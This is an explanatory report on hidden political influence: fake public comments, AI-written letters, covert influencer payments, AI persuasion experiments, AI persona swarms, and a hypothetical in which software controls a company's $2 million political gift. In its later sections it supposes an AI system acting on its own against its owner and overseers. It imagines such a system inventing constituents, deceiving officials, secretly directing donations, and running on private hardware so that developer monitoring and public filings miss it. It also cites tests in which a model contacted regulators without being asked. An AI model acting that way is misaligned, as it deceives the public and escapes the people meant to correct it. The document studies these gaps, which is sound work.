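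Broadband for America's members included AT&T and Comcast. The aim, according to internal documents reported by Fortune (2021), was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. But investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", and concluded that they had not broken New York law. Contractors further down the chain had invented the public support that the companies paid for. An AI system that bought comments from the cheapest supplier could pay for the same kind of fraud without intending to.

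Six lead generators paid penalties. Three of them had also worked on more than 100 unrelated campaigns, which produced another million fake comments and over 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

The fake comments probably did not change the FCC's decision. The commissioners voted three to two along party lines, and the chairman had opposed the rules for years. Within months, data scientist Jeff Kao had found 1.3 million comments that someone had built from a single template by swapping in synonyms, but the Attorney General's office needed subpoenas, and took until 2021, to find out who had paid for fake comments.

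### Southern California's gas heater rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. An agenda item usually gets fewer than ten comments, but the board received more than 20,000 opposing these rules. It rejected the rules seven to five.

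A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found in public records that the comments had come through CiviClick, which calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign in a sponsored article but would not tell the newspaper who had paid for it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. This connection is a good reason to ask whether the utility paid, but it is not evidence that it did.

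Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that agency staff tried to check the comments by contacting 172 of the people named as senders. Five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had written the comments and three knew nothing about them. Staff also found several messages sent from one CiviClick email address under different people's names, and one message that thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule his own staff had drafted.

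Three denials are good evidence that some comments were submitted without the named person's knowledge. They are almost no help in estimating how many, because 97% of the people the agency contacted never answered. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company approached more than half a million people from its database. If so, getting 20,000 comments would have required about 4% of them to agree, which a real campaign might manage.

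Nobody has shown that AI wrote the comments, although many accounts describe them as AI-generated. Takemura reports that Clevinger denies using AI in this campaign but confirms that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The more serious allegation, that someone used people's names without permission, does not depend on whether AI was used.

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The margin was two votes, so any of these pressures could have been decisive.

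The funding is better documented in a similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 letters against phasing out gas water heaters came from a software company paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group. Lobbying disclosures show that Chevron, a member of the council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council would not say what the money was for. Takemura identifies the software company as Speak4 and dates its emails to 2025, so Chevron's payment may have come after at least some of them. Ten people whose names were on letters told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent them.

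In North Carolina, two county commissioners discovered the problem when they replied to emails from another CiviClick campaign, which supported a gas pipeline. The supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several parts of the country receiving apparently fake messages against renewable energy.

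### Two early experiments with machine-written letters

In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, tested whether he could submit machine-written comments to a government website without being detected. Idaho had asked the federal government for permission to add work requirements to Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on comments people had made about similar proposals. His program then wrote and submitted 1,001 comments over four days.

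Weiss's machine-generated comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments the website received. When he asked people to sort a sample of human and machine comments, they did no better than guessing. He then told the government which comments were his and withdrew them, so the experiment could not show whether they would have affected the decision.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran a larger test in 2020 to see whether politicians would reply. *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) reports that they sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, the successor to Weiss's model, wrote the rest. The emails took positions from both left and right on six issues, including gun control, health and education.

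Legislators replied to the machine-written emails only about two percentage points less often than to human-written ones. On three of the issues, the researchers could not detect a difference. A reply is only modest evidence that an office believed an email was genuine, because it can send a polite answer to someone it suspects is a crank. But the replies show that staff spent time on emails from constituents who didn't exist.

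### What newer models change

By 2019 a model could write a short comment that readers took for human work. An agent running on a current model can read a proposed regulation, refer to a local example, fill in the agency's form and answer a follow-up email, none of which Weiss's program could do. The agent could also write a few technical comments detailed enough that a federal agency would have to answer them.

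Farrell and Schneier pointed out in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that investigators caught the FCC campaign because it was relatively crude. Kao's method of looking for swapped synonyms would not work on letters a model wrote from scratch. But investigators also have evidence that doesn't depend on wording, such as when the letters arrived, which accounts sent them and who paid for the software.

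They can also ask the people named as senders whether they sent the messages, but an email may go to an address that the faker controls. A phone call or a letter to the person's home is a better test, though South Coast's response rate suggests that this would take many calls and letters.

Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg story quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Such systems would check for AI writing, but agencies need to know whether a comment came from a real constituent. The systems could block a pensioner who asked a chatbot to tidy up her letter, while letting through forged letters that someone typed by hand.

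California tried to draw this distinction in a law signed on 30 September 2026. *SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026) bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a human being contacted a government agency. The state's older bot law applies to deception meant to sell something or influence "a vote in an election", which would not cover comments to an air quality board. The new law also says that AI systems do not count as members of the public under several state laws on meetings, records and rulemaking. People may still use AI to take part, as long as they do not send far more than an ordinary person would.

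Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed SB 1159 because they doubted that officials could tell whether people were real without interrogating them. They also worried that an agency might label an inconvenient critic an AI and ignore her (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1159*, 2026).

The ban would not cover a campaign that used real people's names without using AI. CiviClick's chief executive says his company's tools in Southern California did not use AI, though his description does not include the allegation about names. The ban also applies only to a "person" who acts knowingly. If an autonomous AI system invented constituents on its own, without its owner's knowledge, the owner would probably not have broken the rule, and the system could not break it because it is not a person.

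### Real people with a hidden organiser

An organiser can avoid forgery by getting real people to send the messages. *Puppets or partners?*, by Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), calls one version of this "cyborg propaganda". The organiser sends an instruction through an app, an AI model rewrites it in the style of each supporter, and the supporters post the results on their own accounts. Anyone who checks will find a real person who agreed to post, but readers don't know that hundreds of apparently separate opinions came from one instruction.

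Parts of this system are already on sale. Kunst and colleagues cite reporting on LogiVote, a platform that writes unique comments for users to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Their paper relies partly on companies' marketing material, which is much better evidence of what the companies want to sell than of how well their products work.

Political parties and charities have always given supporters suggested wording, and the paper takes seriously the view that these tools let ordinary people pool their influence. But if an AI system set up a campaign through a company, its supporters might not know whom they were helping, as supporters of a known campaign do. They could truthfully tell an investigator that they had agreed with every word, so the useful evidence would be in the app's accounts and instructions.

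### Paid influencers and the Tenet Media case

Social media influencers, unlike invented constituents, have audiences that already trust them. During the 2024 election, groups approached more than a quarter of online creators about promoting political content. Fees ranged from a few thousand dollars a post to $100,000 for people with millions of followers, according to the Brennan Center's *Online Ad Spending in 2024 Election Totaled at Least $1.9 Billion* (2025).

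Federal rules don't require the platform, the sponsor or the influencer to tell the public that a political post was paid for. The Federal Trade Commission requires influencers to disclose when they are paid to promote a product, but not when they are paid to promote a politician. Campaigns report what they pay marketing firms, so researchers know that the Democratic National Committee and Kamala Harris's campaign spent more than $4 million with such firms. The reports don't list which influencers got the money.

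A sponsor that is not a campaign can leave even less of a record. The Brennan Center describes a network of influencers who spread unfounded sexual allegations about Harris before the election. One reportedly made more than $20,000, and the public never learned who paid. Petry reports that California requires a disclaimer on paid political posts, but that influencers were accused of leaving it out during the state's 2026 race for governor.

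The best-documented case of secret payments involves Tenet Media, a Tennessee company that published videos by well-known right-wing commentators. In September 2024 the Justice Department charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with sending it almost $10 million. According to the indictment, they hid behind an invented European investor, "Eduard Grigoriann". When one commentator asked about him, Tenet's founders passed on a fictitious profile. One contract offered a commentator $400,000 a month for four videos a week, plus a $100,000 signing bonus.

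According to prosecutors, the founders knew their backers were Russian and kept this from the commentators. The commentators said they were victims. The indictment charged neither the founders nor the commentators. Tenet published nearly 2,000 videos, which had more than 16 million views on YouTube alone. The company closed soon after the charges became public, and the two Russians remained out of reach of American courts.

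Grigoriann existed only as a name, a profile and some emails, all of which an AI system could produce. The commentators had strong reasons to believe he was real, since he paid very well and let them keep saying roughly what they already said. But somebody still had to run the company and supply the money. Prosecutors traced the money through wire transfers from shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius. Notes on some of the transfers described them as payments for electronics.

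Prosecutors charged the two Russians with conspiring to violate the Foreign Agents Registration Act and to launder money, not with breaking campaign finance law. Both charges depended on the client being foreign. If a Delaware company run by software had paid the same commentators with its own money, neither charge would have applied. Most of the videos would not have counted as election spending either, because they contained no appeal to vote a particular way.

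The AI industry has also used influencers. According to Tech Oversight's (2026) summary of a Wired report, Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, used vendors to approach left-leaning lifestyle influencers without disclosing the funding. Tech Oversight is a campaign group critical of the industry. Nothing suggests that an AI system, rather than people, made those decisions.

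### Bought accounts and a news site without reporters

Buying an established social media account is an alternative to hiring an influencer. Petry describes political operatives buying accounts with thousands of followers, deleting the old posts and renaming the accounts. The followers stay, and it is nearly impossible for outsiders to trace the account's posts to its new owner. An AI system would need only a means of payment and a willing seller to do the same, although the platform may have records of the change.

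A front news site can give the same message more authority. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the pro-regulation AI advocacy group Encode, got an email from a "Michael Chen". Chen said he was writing about a Tennessee AI bill for *The Wire by Acutus* and offered only a written interview. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies. Johnston found no trace of a reporter by that name at Acutus, according to Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*.

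Johnston also examined the site's code, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). The code showed that AI had written almost all the articles, and he was able to reconstruct the form a person would fill in to order one. This is strong evidence that the newsroom was fake. The form suggests that people chose the subjects, which would make the AI their tool.

The evidence about who paid is much weaker. Model Republic's headline says that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it", but the site's most direct link was to a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs. Novus lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client, and Targeted Victory's co-founder Zac Moffatt co-runs the super PAC, Leading the Future. These links are a good reason to investigate, but none of them shows a payment. A public relations firm can have many clients, and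 any or none of them might have ordered the site.

The headline also attributes the OpenAI president's gifts to the company. The super PAC told Transformer that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* adds that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, was consulted when the group was starting up. The newsletter Obsolete has also questioned OpenAI's attempts to distance itself from the super PAC. So evidence connects OpenAI's leaders to the super PAC, but there is no public evidence that an AI company paid for the news site.

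Calvin became suspicious because the sender used a generic email address, shared a loaded headline in advance and would not talk on the phone. A better system might avoid these mistakes, but it would still be easy to find out that the reporter had no track record.

### How well AI persuades people

Fake letters can work without changing voters' minds, because they only have to mislead the official who reads them. Two experiments from 2026 give very different impressions of how good AI is at changing what voters think.

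Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026). AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity. Getting people to donate is a harder test than asking whether they have changed their opinion.

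However, the participants had agreed to a conversation, and most voters try to avoid political ones. Persuading people better than a canvasser does may not win many votes either, since Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact has little effect in general elections.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to secret influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, participants' opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

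Persuasion seems to depend on making the case directly. A chatbot that slips an argument into a conversation about something else has less chance to explain it or answer objections. This is reassuring about one of the more frightening possibilities, that a popular assistant could quietly change its users' politics. A shift of 1 point across millions of users could still matter in a very close election, but an operation on that scale would need control of a widely used product.

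The experiment hid the chatbot's purpose. An AI system could instead argue openly while pretending to be a person. The best evidence for this comes from an unpublished study by researchers at the University of Zurich. For several months ending in early 2025, they ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments, sometimes posing as a trauma counsellor or a victim of abuse. A draft reported that they changed people's minds several times as often as human users did. The forum's moderators found out only when the researchers told them, and after the resulting outcry the university said the results would not be published.

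An unpublished draft is weak support for an exact figure, and people on that forum have asked to hear opposing arguments. But neither point easily explains why users failed to notice the accounts. Together with the 21-point result, that failure suggests that an AI persuader loses much less by hiding its identity than by hiding its argument.

### Many AI personas at once

In January 2026, the journal *Science* published a warning by 22 researchers about large groups of AI personas. The paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a common goal while saying different things, and adapt to how people respond. These swarms can work across several platforms with little human supervision.

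Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted the same words at the same times. Agents with different styles and habits would be harder to spot. They could join a community, learn its slang, test thousands of messages and stay for years. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about "synthetic consensus", in which people change their views because everyone around them seems to agree. Neither 2026 experiment tested this, since both involved one AI talking to one person.

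The paper presents these harms as conditional, and its historical example shows why. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran thousands of fake Twitter accounts, but 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The authors think AI could overcome some limits of operations run by people, such as cost and speed. However, cheap text alone will not get strangers to notice and care about a new account.

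Influence operations have started using AI. In July 2024 the Justice Department disrupted a Russian network of AI-generated American personas on X. Leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system for profiling people and adapting propaganda to them, and one file covered 117 members of Congress, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*. The file is evidence of interest in those members, but it doesn't show that anyone influenced them. In both cases the known operators were people working for a state or a company.

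An AI system with a small budget would probably gain more by deceiving a few officials about public opinion than by trying to change public opinion. Swaying a national electorate requires a huge audience, and Velez and colleagues' result suggests that a disguised message would sway each person very little. In Southern California, the vote would have gone the other way if two board members had switched sides. That campaign was vulnerable to detection because the agency could contact the supposed senders. Three of the five who answered said they had never written.

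## Who would notice: what filings show and who checks them

Staff in Southern California could check a suspicious comment by contacting the person named on it. A political payment is harder to check because the name on an FEC report is often a nonprofit's or a company's, and the people behind that organization may appear only in records the public can't see.

### Following an invented $2 million

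In this hypothetical example, a House race takes place in November 2026. Tallow Creek LLC is a small Delaware software company with one owner, Ellen Marsh. On 3 August it gives $2 million to Bright Rivers Action, an established 501(c)(4) nonprofit. On 8 September the nonprofit gives $2 million to a super PAC, Bright Rivers Fund. Starting on 15 September, the super PAC spends $1.6 million on ads attacking one of the candidates, and from 20 October it spends $400,000 on more ads. Everyone files truthfully and on time. The company never told the nonprofit what to do with the money, so the nonprofit is not a straw donor.

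The public learns about the ads sooner than about the donor. Under the FEC's *48-hour reports* guidance, a committee that spends $10,000 or more on independent ads in a race must report them within 48 hours after they appear. From the 19th day before the election, the FEC's *24-hour reports* guidance lowers the threshold to $1,000 and shortens the deadline to 24 hours. The committee can wait until its next regular report to name the donor. The FEC's *Quarterly filers* page gives 15 October as the deadline for reporting money received between July and September.

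The nonprofit's annual tax return comes last. The public version leaves out donors' names. But it shows the size of each large gift unless the amount would probably identify the donor, according to the IRS's *Guidance Under Section 6033 Regarding the Reporting Requirements of Exempt Organizations* (2020).

| Record | Date | What it names | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's formation certificate | Before the payments | Tallow Creek and its registered agent | Anyone |
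| Bank's file on the company | When the account opened | Marsh, as owner and as the person in charge | The bank, and investigators with a subpoena |
| Bank records of the first gift | 3 August 2026 | Tallow Creek and the nonprofit | The banks, their customers, and investigators with a subpoena |
| Nonprofit's donor file | 3 August | Tallow Creek | The nonprofit, the IRS if it examines the group, and investigators with a subpoena |
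| Television stations' political files | When the super PAC books the ads | The super PAC and its officers | Anyone |
| Super PAC's 48-hour report | By 17 September | The firm paid for the ads, the amount and the candidate attacked | Anyone |
| Super PAC's quarterly report | 15 October | The nonprofit, as donor of $2 million on 8 September | Anyone |
| Super PAC's 24-hour report | By 21 October | The same details for the later ads | Anyone |
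| Super PAC's post-election report | 3 December | The later ads again | Anyone |
| Nonprofit's annual return | May 2027, or November with an extension | Its officers, its gift to the super PAC and an unnamed donor of $2 million | Anyone |

Voters can learn the nonprofit's name 19 days before the election. In 2027 a reporter might notice that one unnamed donor gave the nonprofit exactly as much as the nonprofit gave the super PAC. A similar clue led to the case against the American Conservative Union, which began when a watchdog group read the union's tax return. In it, the union reported $1.71 million as money it had passed straight on to another political organisation. But the reporter would still need a source inside the nonprofit to link the donation to Tallow Creek, and then someone who knew the company to link it to Marsh.

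In an AI-directed version of the $2 million payment, Marsh uses an AI system as an adviser. It compares several dozen House races, suggests three and recommends the nonprofit. She reads its memo, crosses out two of the races and approves the payment herself.

Alternatively, Marsh forms the company, opens its bank account, gives the AI system the login details and never looks at the account again. The system earns or receives the money, picks the nonprofit, answers emails from the nonprofit's fundraiser in the company's name and sends the payment. The AI system controls the $2 million, and Marsh owns the company in name only.

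Every row of the table is the same in both versions. The bank's file lists Marsh as the person in charge, which was true when she opened the account. The donor file lists the company, which did give the money.

Stronger disclosure of ownership wouldn't separate them either. If the nonprofit had to publish its donors and every company had to publish its owners, a voter could trace the money from the ads to Marsh in an afternoon. That would be a large improvement on current disclosure. But if she had left everything to the software, the records would still name her, and she could not tell voters why her company opposed that candidate.

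Naming Marsh as the donor is mostly enough for collecting a penalty, because she owns the money, could have stopped the payment, and is the person a court would hold responsible. It is less useful to voters, who are supposed to use the donor's name to judge what the donor wants. They could not infer the software's interests from Marsh's other interests.

The evidence that would distinguish the two versions is in Tallow Creek's messages, its bank login records and whatever the AI developer has kept. The memo with two races crossed out might be the clearest evidence. If there were no such memo, an investigator would have to be careful about drawing conclusions, because Marsh might have approved everything by phone. Interviewing her would probably settle the question quickly, but nothing in the filings gives anyone a reason to do so.

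### The FEC's missing votes

The FEC would normally ask where Bright Rivers Action got its money, but it has been unable to open an investigation since 1 May 2025, because that takes four votes and it has had too few commissioners. Only two of its six seats have been filled since October 2025. By December 2026, more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting, and roughly a third of them were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

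NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026) gives the chair's own counts of the backlog as 190 matters in December 2025 and 195 a few months later. Some of the stalled investigations date from 2022 and 2023. CBS News' *The nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reported in October that the FEC had two members as it headed into what forecasters expected to be the most expensive election cycle on record.

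FEC staff have continued to publish reports and flag missing data or excessive contributions. They would have posted the Bright Rivers filings online as usual, and would have had no reason to question them because nothing in them was missing or excessive.

The FEC had lost its quorum three times before, but never for more than about nine months, according to *Federal Election Commission* (Garrett, 2025), a briefing for Congress. President Trump nominated two Republicans to the commission, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee advanced them on a party-line vote on 1 December. The full Senate was due to vote on 7 December on a package of more than 100 nominees that included both, and their confirmation looked likely.

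With Stow and Woodson, the FEC could again open investigations, approve settlements, issue advisory opinions and defend itself in court (Gordon and Svoboda, 2026, *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum*). But it would have two Democrats, two Republicans and two empty seats. Most decisions need four votes, so any one commissioner could block them. Shana Broussard, the Democratic chair, told NOTUS that there would be "additional work from the commissioners to get to four votes".

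Even a full commission often fails to reach four votes. No party may hold more than three of the six seats, so a party-line split leaves a case one vote short. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, reported in *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (2017) that commissioners deadlocked on about 3% of the substantive votes in enforcement cases closed in 2006 and about 30% in those closed in 2016.

Ravel took part in those disputes, and her Republican colleagues saw them differently. Congress designed the FEC so that neither party could use it against the other, and some split votes reflect real doubt about what the law requires. The design is defensible on those grounds, but it causes the most trouble when legal questions are new. Commissioners spent years split over the basic question of whose name belongs on an LLC's gift to a super PAC, and a case about a company controlled by software would raise harder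 questions.

Campaign law gives complainants another route. If the FEC does nothing about a complaint for 120 days, the person who filed it can sue the agency. If the agency then ignores a court order to act, the complainant can sue the alleged offender directly and demand documents through the court. A watchdog group could in principle get Tallow Creek's records this way, but it would first have to allege that somebody broke the law, and in the invented case nobody did.

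The FEC has also lost many experienced staff. Greenwood cites an estimate in the agency's annual financial report that it lost 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in the 2026 fiscal year. A restored commission will have fewer experienced people to work through 300 cases, and it will immediately have to decide which of the oldest to let expire.

### What prosecutors can do, and when they choose to

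The Justice Department can bring a criminal case without the FEC's permission, and Garrett notes that the FEC's loss of its quorum does not affect criminal enforcement. Prosecutors can use grand jury subpoenas, search warrants and plea bargains with people who know what happened. A knowing and wilful violation of campaign finance law involving $25,000 or more in a year carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors often add charges of conspiracy, fraud or lying to the government, as they did against Lev Parnas.

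With these powers, investigators could find out within weeks whether Marsh or her software had chosen Bright Rivers Action. But they would first need to suspect a crime, such as the software sending the money through straw donors, and an open, lawful donation would give them no grounds to investigate.

Federal prosecutors also answer to political appointees. In September 2024 they charged New York's mayor, Eric Adams, with offences including taking illegal foreign money through straw donors, and he pleaded not guilty. In February 2025 the Justice Department's new leadership ordered them to drop the case, writing in a memo that it had decided this without assessing the strength of the evidence. The judge dismissed the charges that April and barred the department from bringing them again. In the same period the department's Public Integrity Section, which handles many corruption and campaign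 finance cases, shrank from about 30 prosecutors to a handful.

The department also changed its policy on foreign agents. On 5 February 2025, her first day as attorney general, Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct similar to "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She told the unit that enforces it to focus on civil cases and guidance, and she disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence.

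There was a case for this, because FARA is broad and vague, and lawyers in both parties had complained for years that ordinary advocates couldn't tell whether it covered them. But the civil alternative is weak. The department can ask a court to order someone to register, but FARA has no civil fines. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in a case against the casino owner Steve Wynn that the department cannot force a person to register after the work for the foreign client has ended. If an operation ended before anyone noticed it, the department could not seek a civil fine or an order to register.

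Under the 2025 policy, a hidden lobbying campaign like Manafort's would probably not lead to FARA charges on its own. The Tenet Media case is more borderline, because a state broadcaster paid for the videos, but making videos is not much like traditional espionage.

### What the tax authority sees

The IRS could demand Bright Rivers Action's donor file, which would name Tallow Creek. But it would first have to pick the nonprofit for an examination from the roughly 1.9 million tax-exempt organisations it oversees.

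The IRS completed 15% fewer examinations of exempt organisations in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2021, according to TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters. It revoked the status of 44 groups after examining them, down from 94. The wider division's quick compliance checks, which look at particular items on a return, fell from 13,349 to 4,622, and the division planned to give the unfinished ones to the four employees still doing that work.

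New recruits had begun to push the number of examinations back up in 2025. But by January 2026 the division had lost 723 people, about 32% of its staff, to resignation offers and other incentives to leave.

The IRS automatically revoked another 56,932 tax exemptions in 2025 because those groups had not filed for three consecutive years. This check identifies abandoned groups but would not flag one that files on time.

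Since 2020, 501(c)(4) groups like Bright Rivers Action have not had to give the IRS their donors' names. Congress never required them to. The IRS did so by regulation, extending a statutory requirement for 501(c)(3) charities to other groups, and a future Treasury could restore the rule the same way. Even then, the IRS generally could not disclose the names, because tax law makes returns confidential unless an exception applies.

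In April 2026 the Treasury announced a revision of Form 990. According to Covington's *Treasury Announces IRS Plans to Revise Form 990* (2026), the revision focuses on government grants, government contracts and fiscal sponsorship at 501(c)(3) groups. Experts quoted in eJewishPhilanthropy's *What do looming changes to 990 Forms mean for nonprofits?* said that funders could still hide their donations.

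Democrats also doubt that the administration will apply the scrutiny fairly. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Scrutiny of Tax-Exempt Status Leaves Democrats Skittish* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden accuses the administration of political targeting. If politics determines which groups face tax examinations, a group that backs the party in power is less likely to face one, whoever controls its money.

The IRS sometimes fails to publish information it already has. The Guardian's *IRS glitch masked $51m in political donations, finance watchdog says* (2026) reports that an error left disclosures blank where they should have shown donations to section 527 political groups, which must name their donors. The Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that tracks corporate political spending, drew attention to the gap.

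### Banks and public ledgers

Banks must send FinCEN a suspicious activity report when a transaction of $5,000 or more appears to involve the proceeds of crime or has no apparent lawful purpose. They normally have 30 days to file and may not tell the customer. FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Investigators could not read that many one by one, so they mostly search the reports for names they already have.

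A bank might report Tallow Creek if its account had been quiet for months, received $2 million and sent it all out within days. It would be much less likely to report a company with steady sales that made a large gift to a well-known nonprofit. Who decided on the gift would make almost no difference to the bank's decision. A bank may be able to tell that software rather than a person is logging in, but this will become a weaker warning sign as more companies let agents make their payments.

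Bank reports have exposed hidden political money at least once, through an illegal leak. In 2018 the public learned that AT&T and Novartis had paid Michael Cohen's shell company. The details came from suspicious activity reports that John Fry, an IRS analyst, had looked up and leaked to the lawyer who published them. Fry pleaded guilty to unlawful disclosure. The bank had already reported the payments to FinCEN, but without the leak voters would probably not have heard about them.

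Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record. Investigators group wallets that seem to belong to one owner, such as those that fund the same transaction, and follow the payments until they reach an exchange that has identified its customer. In 2018 prosecutors charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers with hacking Democratic Party organisations during the 2016 campaign. In the indictment, they linked the website that published stolen emails to other parts of the operation, partly because both were paid for from the same pool of bitcoin.

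If Tallow Creek had paid in cryptocurrency, this kind of tracing could lead to its account at an exchange and, through it, to Marsh. Tracing would be no better than a bank record at showing whether she or her software sent the payment. It is also less reliable when money passes through a service that pools many users' funds.

### Advertising platforms, reporters and insiders

Advertising platforms know more than most voters about who pays for ads. In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that Russia's Internet Research Agency had bought about 3,000 ads for roughly $100,000 over two years, paying for some of them in roubles. Facebook found the ads by reviewing its own records, ten months after the 2016 election.

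Facebook then began verifying political advertisers. In October 2018, Vice News reporters tested the new system by applying to run ads labelled as paid for by each of the 100 US senators, and Facebook approved all of them. It had checked the identity of the person placing the ads, but not whether the named sponsor was involved. The platforms have since tightened their rules. They would still find no violation in the Bright Rivers case, because the super PAC really did pay for the ads. They would also have no record of Tallow Creek, because it was never their customer.

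Reporters and watchdog groups do much of the checking that regulators don't. They can compare filings, visit addresses and phone people, and they don't need four votes to start. About two months after Parnas's company made its gift, the Campaign Legal Center questioned the company because it could find no sign of a real business. Tallow Creek would be less likely to stand out, since it sells software and has a website. Reporters also can't issue subpoenas, so they depend on somebody being willing to talk.

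Insiders have been the most productive source. A consultant's recordings helped convict Larry Householder, and hired actors exposed Entergy's campaign in New Orleans. Control by software might matter most here. If Marsh made the decision, she may have discussed the gift with a colleague, an accountant or her husband, but if the software made it, possibly nobody at Tallow Creek knows about the gift. People at the nonprofit know, but they think it was an ordinary donation from an ordinary company.

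An AI system might conceivably report its owner. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model had evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to email and instructions to act boldly, and sometimes wrote to regulators or the press without being asked. The tests were artificial, and several newer models have since replaced that one. Such reports could help only against a human who was using an AI system, because a system pursuing its own political aims would have no reason to report itself.

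### What AI developers can see

If an AI system runs on its developer's servers, the developer can see things that no regulator can, including the instructions, the answers and the tools the system used. The developer can then act on this information. For example, OpenAI said on 8 October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, October 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

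OpenAI says the Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of the false claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, whose names appeared on nearly 100 articles published or republished by about a dozen outlets. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

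The research centre illustrates why developer monitoring is useful. Its staff could have answered a reporter's questions honestly without revealing anything, and a company register would have listed it as a research centre. The people running it exposed themselves through what they typed into ChatGPT.

This is still OpenAI's own description of the operations it caught, and it can't show how many the company missed. By the time OpenAI banned the accounts, they had already been used for a good deal of work, including forgeries that reached the public. Anthropic also found its models' intrusions into outside systems only by searching its records afterwards.

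Developers monitor for signs of abuse, such as forged documents, invented journalists or malicious code. Marsh's request for advice on House races contains none of these. Companies can lawfully ask for political advice, so a developer that flagged every such request would be watching many lawful customers. The emails to the nonprofit's fundraiser would also look like ordinary business correspondence. The developer might therefore hold the best evidence of whether Marsh or her software chose the gift but have no reason to look at it.

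Developers might not keep that evidence for long, because they delete many records after a set period and some business customers arrange for them to keep none. Customers might also object to a developer's staff reading their political plans, particularly when people who lead or invest in AI companies are funding their own super PACs.

None of this monitoring covers a model that runs on private hardware. Developers such as Mistral in France and Moonshot in China publish the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) for some of their models, and anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. The developer then sees no requests and has no account to ban. A company that rents out the computers can normally see how much processing its customer uses, but has little reason to examine what the model writes. The only logs are the ones the operator chooses to keep, so an investigator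 would have to find and seize the machine before anyone wiped it.

If the Russian operators had forged their documents with a downloaded model, OpenAI would have had nothing to find, but the operators would still have needed an office, paid staff and outlets willing to repeat their claims. Similarly, moving Tallow Creek's software to a private machine would remove the developer's records but would not change any row of the table.

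### How known schemes came to light

| Case | What exposed it | Evidence that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Parnas and Fruman's company | A watchdog's complaint about a donor with no visible business | Bank and loan records |
| FTX executives' donations | The collapse of the exchange | Company records and insiders' testimony |
| American Conservative Union | Its own tax return, read by a watchdog | A settlement with the FEC |
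| FirstEnergy and Generation Now | A consultant who went to the FBI | Recordings and bank records |
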